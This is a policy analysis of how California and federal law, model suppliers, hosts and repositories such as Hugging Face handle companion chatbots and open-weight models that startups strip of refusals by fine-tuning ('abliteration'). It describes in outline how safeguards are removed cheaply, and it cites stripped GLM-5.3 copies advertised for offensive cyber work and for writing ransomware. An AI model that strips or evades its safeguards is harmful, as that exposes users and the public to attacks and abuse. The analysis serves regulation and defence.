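The text of the law, as published by CalMatters (2026), addresses behaviour that scoring for engagement can encourage. An operator must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, discouraging breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child gets at most one hour per session and two hours a day, receives no push notifications, and uses a chatbot that does not remember earlier conversations.

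Operators that let children use their chatbots must also assess the risks before launching a new or substantially modified one. A modification is substantial if it materially changes what the chatbot does or how well it performs. A startup that switched models or removed its model's refusals would probably need a new assessment, even if the change took only a few minutes of computing. This definition is a better test for dangerous modifications than the EU's, but it applies only to companion chatbots that children use.

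Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, so one negligent violation affecting 1,000 children could cost a startup $5 million. Operators must also pay for independent audits, the first by 2029, but those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares nearly every startup this expense, including one as large as Chai, but a company with few staff and millions of users can do as much harm as a large company.

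The change of laws seems to leave a gap in the duties towards known minors. SB 243's duties apparently end when Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but most of the duties replacing them don't start until July 1. The suicide protocol applies throughout.

The new law does little for adults. An operator that excludes children only has to check ages and publicly describe how it does so. Another bill, SB 300, would strengthen SB 243's rule on sexual content for minors. It passed the Senate 38 to 0 in January 2026 and was in an Assembly committee in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

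### Character.AI's bankruptcy

No publicly reported court decision has tested SB 243. The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) announced a suit in August alleging that Character.AI's chatbots can contribute to addiction, self-harm and sexual exploitation, but its announcement does not mention the law. State officials have relied mainly on broader consumer-protection and privacy laws.

Character.AI's later bankruptcy shows why duties set by law matter. In October, 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the company. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) explains that Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, and that the states feared a buyer could reverse this. A buyer that offered the service in California would become its operator and have to follow SB 243, but nothing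 would require it to keep the voluntary restrictions.

A buyer could also acquire people's conversations. In November, 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to auction the platform with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives December 1 as the planned auction date. Bankruptcy also weakens a law that relies on private lawsuits, because an injured user may win damages that the company cannot pay.

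### One startup under both laws

Suppose a startup downloads an open-weight model with a trillion weights that its developer trained on 20 trillion tokens, at a computing cost of $150 million. By the EU's formula, training took about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just enough for SB 1047 to cover the model. The startup removes the model's refusals by fine-tuning it on 250,000 tokens, which takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is one 20-millionth of the amount needed to make the startup a developer under the bill. The startup then sells a companion app to Californians.

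| | SB 1047, had it become law | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Test what modified copies could do, take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and pay for yearly audits | No duties, unless it also runs a companion chatbot |
| The startup | No duties as a developer | Disclose that the chatbot is an AI, maintain a suicide protocol, protect known minors, and report yearly from July 2027 |
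| The app encourages a user's suicide | Not a critical harm | The startup may face a lawsuit if it broke the law |
| Someone uses the app to help make a biological weapon | The state could sue the developer if it had not taken reasonable care | Not covered |

Neither measure would have required the startup to restore the model's refusals. The startup could meet its duties under SB 243 with safeguards outside the model, such as a filter that detects talk of suicide, blocks harmful replies and shows a helpline. A helpline message alone would not be enough if the chatbot went on encouraging suicide, because the protocol the law requires must also aim to prevent that content.

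California would also have had difficulty enforcing SB 1047 against developers in China, where many of the best open-weight models are made. It can more easily enforce a law against a startup that deploys these models, since the startup needs customers in the state and usually a listing in an American app store.

If the startup used a smaller model, such as one with 70 billion weights trained on 2 trillion tokens, SB 1047 would have put no duties on anyone, but the startup's duties under SB 243 would be the same.

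### SB 53 and the federal commitments

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law on advanced models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties are for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no shutdown requirement. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for focusing on the largest models, but SB 53 also focuses on them. An ordinary startup that fine-tunes someone else's model falls far below the computing threshold.

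The main federal commitments also concern large companies. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary. Startups that have not signed it have made no commitments under it. Robles (2026) writes in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

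Federal testing of advanced models is voluntary as well. The White House finalised a framework for it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders could not tell whether it set special rules for open-weight models. The government does test some of these models, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but that test was not a licence to publish.

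A Senate draft would go further. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Blocking an open-weight model would be useful mainly before its release.

The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, which no general federal law does now. A House draft from June would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would threaten SB 53 more than SB 243, which regulates a product offered to the public rather than the training of a model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)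 quotes a safety group's objection that the plan would do too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Many states want Congress to set a minimum standard for child safety that states can exceed. In November, 45 attorneys general again backed the Senate's version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would let states continue their own work to protect children, according to *Attorney General Bonta Reaffirms Support for Federal Legislation to Protect Kids Online* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

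## Proposals for duties on modifiers, model hosts and model suppliers

Removing a model's safeguards does not clearly trigger duties for a company under either the EU's one-third rule or California's law on companion chatbots. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers three ways to fill this gap. Governments could regulate modifiers directly, make suppliers limit the risk of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, under which people can sue over harm. The paper recommends guidance now and supplier duties in any law on advanced models, with narrow duties on modifiers only if these measures prove inadequate.

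### Duties on modifiers

The case for placing duties directly on modifiers is that they can remove the safeguards the law requires of a supplier. If the law covers only suppliers, a regulator cannot act against the company that removed them.

The main difficulty is the number of modifiers. Microsoft's service for renting and customising OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Regulators could not examine them all closely, and compliance costs fall hardest on small companies. Tests based on a company's size, spending or computing would narrow the field but miss cheap ways of removing safeguards. Williams and colleagues instead suggest three questions:

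- Does the law already regulate the original model?
- Did the modifier intentionally or knowingly change its safeguards in a significant way?
- Does the modifier have another reason to think the change could create an unacceptable risk, such as a supplier's warning, a large gain in a dangerous ability or heavy use of computing?

A company would have duties if the answer to the first question and at least one of the others was yes. It would have to register, describe the change and the intended use, and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had added enough protection. The law could exempt changes to a model whose supplier had shown it to be harmless enough even without safeguards.

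For heavy computing, the paper mentions a threshold of 10% of the amount that brings an original model under regulation. With the EU's figure of 10²⁵ operations for advanced models, that would be 10²⁴ operations. The question about safeguards has no minimum amount of computing, so it would apply to a startup that removed an advanced model's refusals with 250,000 tokens of fine-tuning.

A law limited to the most advanced models would probably require a company selling a stripped GLM-5.3 to register. It would not have covered Chai's small model in 2023, and neither would SB 1047.

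The word "knowingly" also gives startups a reason not to test their models. A startup that tests its fine-tuned model and finds the refusals gone might have to register, while one that never tests could plead ignorance. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a short safety test before and after any fine-tuning of a regulated model.

Williams and colleagues want evidence of harm from modified models before governments impose such duties, and in 2025 they found surprisingly few verified cases. This caution protects harmless startups, but models stripped of their safeguards leave few records when run on private computers, so good evidence may never emerge. Registration alone would cost little and, as Williams and colleagues note, would help regulators learn who modifies models and why. Governments could reasonably start with companies that sell access to stripped models.

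### Duties on suppliers, guidance and tort law

Williams and colleagues expect duties on model suppliers to be necessary. A supplier would have to consider likely modifications in its risk assessment, work out which ones are dangerous, and guard against them where it can. A supplier that rents out its model could check customers, monitor and limit their fine-tuning, and cut off anyone who removes the safeguards. It could also leave a safety margin for abilities that customers might add.

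Control over the model makes a difference. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple techniques that often defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place, though Anthropic was testing its own product.

Most of these measures are impractical for open weights, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, but a publisher can still test a model before releasing it. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism proposed that developers of advanced open-weight models try to remove their own safeguards and publish the results, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss. If the safeguards were easy to remove and the model was very capable, the developer might limit or cancel the release.

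Supplier duties can also backfire. A supplier that fears penalties may forbid useful modifications along with dangerous ones. It might also set up a subsidiary to do training forbidden to the parent company, unless the law holds the whole corporate group responsible.

Guidance is quicker to introduce than binding duties. It could advise startups to choose well-documented models, update the documentation when they change a model, and report incidents to the supplier. This would help a startup that wants to behave well but would not deter one that advertises a model without refusals.

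Tort law can deal with harms that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But it applies only after someone has been harmed, and that person may have to prove carelessness without access to the company's records. Official guidance could make carelessness easier to prove by giving courts a standard of reasonable care, so the two work better together.

### What each company can see and stop

Several other companies may stand between a supplier and a startup's users. The table shows what each can normally see and stop.

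| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier renting out a model | Customer accounts, requests, answers and fine-tuning data | Requests, fine-tuning and whole accounts |
| Supplier publishing weights | Public copies and some download figures | The release, before it happens |
| Repository | Uploaded files, their descriptions, publishers' accounts and downloads | Further downloads from its own site |
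| Model host | Which model a customer runs, its requests and its bills | Requests, models and accounts |
| Cloud company renting out computers | Who pays, and for how much computing | The account, usually without inspecting what runs on it |
| App store | The app, its description, its age rating and its developer | New installations and updates |
| Startup | Its users, their conversations and its own safeguards | A reply, a user's access or the whole product |

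Someone who downloads a stripped model and runs it on a home computer avoids nearly all of these controls. The supplier receives no requests, and the person needs no host, cloud account, app store or startup. NPR reported in May 2026 that the model doesn't need an internet connection either. Only the repository could have stopped this person, by refusing the download, and people can get around that by copying the model from a friend.

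A startup with its own servers is outside the control of the supplier, the host and the cloud company, but it still needs customers, so app stores, payment companies and courts can put pressure on it. Very large models are too expensive for most people to run at home, so controls on hosts and cloud companies matter most for the most capable models.

In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people because of pressure from payment processors. But users organised to save the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

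### Hugging Face's rules on stripped models

Hugging Face is the most important repository to consider. It holds more than 3 million models and has more than 18 million users, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). Nvidia agreed in September to buy the company for about $12.9 billion and promised to keep it open to models from every developer. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, so it has little commercial reason to restrict them.

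Hugging Face's policy provides for immediate action against clear violations of its rules or the law, according to ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms. The policy also lets the company moderate content outside the listed categories, so Hugging Face could act against models stripped of refusals without rewriting the policy. Its rules ban models designed for attacks, but the company has not settled whether models without refusals are acceptable.

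Transformer's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* reports that Hugging Face enforces the ban unevenly. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 with "abliterated for offensive cyber" in its title. The same publisher still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to users who accepted a page of conditions. A different publisher's version also remained online, although its makers advertised that it had written working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only the first.

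GitHub, a site for sharing code, has a clearer test for some harms. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* forbids projects that encourage using AI to make child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub considers both how a project works and how its makers market it. A similar test would catch a model whose publisher advertises it for attacks, but the publisher could evade it by uploading the same weights under a blander name. For capable models, a repository would do better to measure how often the model refuses requests and what it can do.

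eSafety's *Hugging Face* explains that a partner company already scans models automatically for malicious code. This protects the downloader's computer but doesn't check what the model will write. Testing refusals would cost more, because someone has to run the model. Hugging Face could limit the expense by testing the most popular uploads, since a small share of publishers accounts for most downloads of modified models.

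Hugging Face also acts as a host through Spaces, which lets visitors run other people's AI tools in a web browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found almost no safeguards on the image-editing tools there. Of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked what users submitted, according to a letter from Senator Maggie Hassan that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published.

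The researchers also set up their own Spaces, without advertising them for sexual content. Of the requests these Spaces received, 73% were sexual. More than 80% of the sexual requests, or at least 58% of all requests, were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly 7% of the sexual requests involved a minor.

Hugging Face has reportedly answered that it could not filter requests or scan outputs across the whole platform. This is true of downloaded models, which it cannot observe, but less convincing for Spaces, which depend on Hugging Face's service. The tools differ too much for one filter to suit them all, but the company could require every public image editor to have its own filter. Individual developers can do this, as shown by the 3% that checked their output.

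### Customer checks by model hosts

Tech Against Terrorism also proposed that model hosts carry out "proportionate due diligence" on customers who run stripped models at scale. The proposal does not give details, but a workable version would have four steps.

The host would first find out which customers use unaligned models. It already knows this for models in its own catalogue. When a customer uploads weights, the host could compare them with known copies or send the model a few hundred harmful requests and count the refusals. Neither method involves reading the customer's traffic.

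Next, the host would ask who the customer is, what the product does, who will use it and what safeguards it has. A security firm could supply its registration details and a client's permission to test a system. A companion app could show its age checks and suicide filter. The host would verify the most important answers, and later review the account if its use changed sharply or somebody complained.

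If "at scale" is defined by volume, the threshold would catch a large startup but miss an attacker who uses few tokens. A companion app with 100,000 users who each use 20,000 tokens a day would use 2 billion tokens daily, while someone planning an attack might need only 200,000 in total, one ten-thousandth of that. A volume threshold therefore makes sense for weak models, whose main danger is to the many people who talk to them. For a stripped model that is very good at hacking, the host should check every customer.

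European law already requires sellers of ingredients for explosives to verify that a buyer has a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious purchases. Williams and colleagues use this example to support customer checks by model suppliers, and it applies equally well to hosts.

Hugging Face asks much less of people who download a model. Most downloads don't require people to explain how they will use the model, although a publisher can choose to set conditions. A host's task is easier than a repository's because the host has a continuing relationship with a paying customer and can withdraw the service.

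Cloud companies also have paying customers, but their checks mostly cover identity, payment and reported abuse. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement would apply to large training runs, but removing a model's refusals takes very little training. A cloud company may also not know which model a customer has installed on a rented computer.

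The host should therefore ask the detailed questions. But if cloud companies checked nothing, a customer rejected by a host could install the same model on a rented computer. Cloud companies should at least know who their customers are and act on credible complaints. A host that strips models itself, as the company Abliteration does, would have a commercial interest in approving customers, so a regulator would need the power to inspect its checks.

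### Could a supplier be liable for a startup's product?

The best-known attempt to hold a technology supplier liable for a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the companion app Character.AI over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used the app. On May 21, 2025, a federal court in Florida let most of the case go ahead, including the wrongful death claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

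Garcia's claim against Google treated it as a component maker. Under American product liability law, a company that supplies a part can be liable if the part itself is defective, or if the company plays a substantial role in building it into a defective product. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), Google argued that Garcia had not identified any Google part in the app or any substantial role Google played in adding one.

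The court found Garcia's allegations about Google sufficient. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, she alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed technology to the app, and substantially participated in integrating its models. Google also licensed Character.AI's technology, hired key engineers from the company and provided it with cloud services.

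At this stage a court assumes a plaintiff's allegations are true, so the court did not find that Google had done what Garcia alleged. Google said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could test the evidence. Other plaintiffs can cite the ruling, but it does not bind other courts.

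The theory would be hard to apply to a publisher of free weights. EleutherAI published GPT-J but took no part in building Chai's app, so a plaintiff could not argue that it played a substantial role in integrating the model. The plaintiff would have to argue that the model itself was defective because it had no safety training. EleutherAI could answer that a base model is more like a raw material, with many harmless uses, and that Chai chose to make it a companion. The Florida court's reasoning would help EleutherAI, because the court traced the harmful conversations to alleged defects in the app's design.

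If a startup had removed the model's refusals, the original publisher could also argue that its own version refused such requests. A plaintiff might reply that the publisher could foresee the change, and this argument is stronger now that abliteration is cheap and common. Product liability also applies mainly to commercial suppliers, so a volunteer might escape it. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service would have a weaker case for exemption.

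A supplier that sends engineers to help a startup build its product faces much more legal risk. This could discourage suppliers from helping startups add safeguards and encourage them to publish the weights without offering any help. Lawmakers could correct this by treating safety assistance as evidence of reasonable care.

### Licence terms

A publisher can also forbid harmful uses in the model's licence. Hugging Face has promoted Open Responsible AI Licenses, which let people use and modify a model but prohibit listed uses. BLOOM, an early open-weight language model, came with such a licence. People who share modified copies must pass on the restrictions.

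Model licences are difficult to enforce. Suppose a startup removes a model's safeguards in breach of its licence and sells access to the result. The publisher has to discover the breach, show that the startup's model was derived from its own, and sue in a country whose courts will uphold the licence. It may gain little even if it wins. People harmed by the product usually cannot enforce the licence because they are not parties to it.

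The legal basis is also uncertain, because copyright protects human authorship and a training program calculates a model's weights. If copyright doesn't cover the weights, the publisher has to show that the startup agreed to a contract. A startup that got the file from someone else may never have agreed to one.

Contract terms work better between companies that deal with each other directly. The law firm Akerman advises businesses to check whether their contracts with vendors address the risk of abliterated models. A toy maker could require its chatbot vendor to name the model, keep its safeguards and give notice before replacing it. Williams and colleagues mention a contract under which a modifier pays any fines that its changes cause. This would give a supplier some protection if the modifier could afford the fines.

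### Objections to new duties

Small companies may be unable to afford compliance, which could leave the market to large ones. Williams and colleagues take this concern seriously and note that AI companies made up about half of the new technology startups valued at over $1 billion in 2024. The best response is to keep the duties narrow. Most startups have no reason to remove a model's refusals, and a short test after fine-tuning costs little. A small security firm that needs a model without refusals would pay more, but it should be able to manage registering and describing its work.

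Open research is harder to protect. Arditi, whose work helped establish abliteration, told the publication Transformer that he felt "a bit torn" about models stripped of their safeguards. Researchers need to remove safeguards to learn how they work, so the law should exempt experiments that researchers do not release to the public. When others need the modified weights to check a result, a repository could limit downloads to researchers it has verified. This limit would exclude some capable amateurs, so it should apply only to models that could do serious damage.

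*Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) urges companies to have an open model ready in advance, because commercial models blocked Hugging Face's requests during the July 2026 breach. Duties on modifiers would not affect such a company if it used an unmodified model, as Hugging Face apparently did with GLM-5.2. A slow customer check could delay a defender who needs a host immediately, but companies can complete these checks before an emergency.

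Monitoring also raises privacy concerns, because it could require suppliers to keep people's conversations for long periods. *Hugging Face遭攻击取证受阻，只能靠国产GLM 5.2救场？* (华, 2026) reports that Hugging Face kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house by running GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Checks on customers and weights avoid much of this problem, since a host can verify a company and test its model without storing conversations. However, the host may miss misuse by a customer who passed the check.

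Finally, companies may move abroad, and models can be hosted there. The models that Civitai banned soon reappeared on another site. Governments can regulate services offered to people in their territory wherever the company is based, as the EU and California already do. A foreign startup still needs to find customers and collect payment, but someone who downloads a free model from a foreign site does not. These duties would therefore restrain companies that sell stripped models far more than individuals who run their own.
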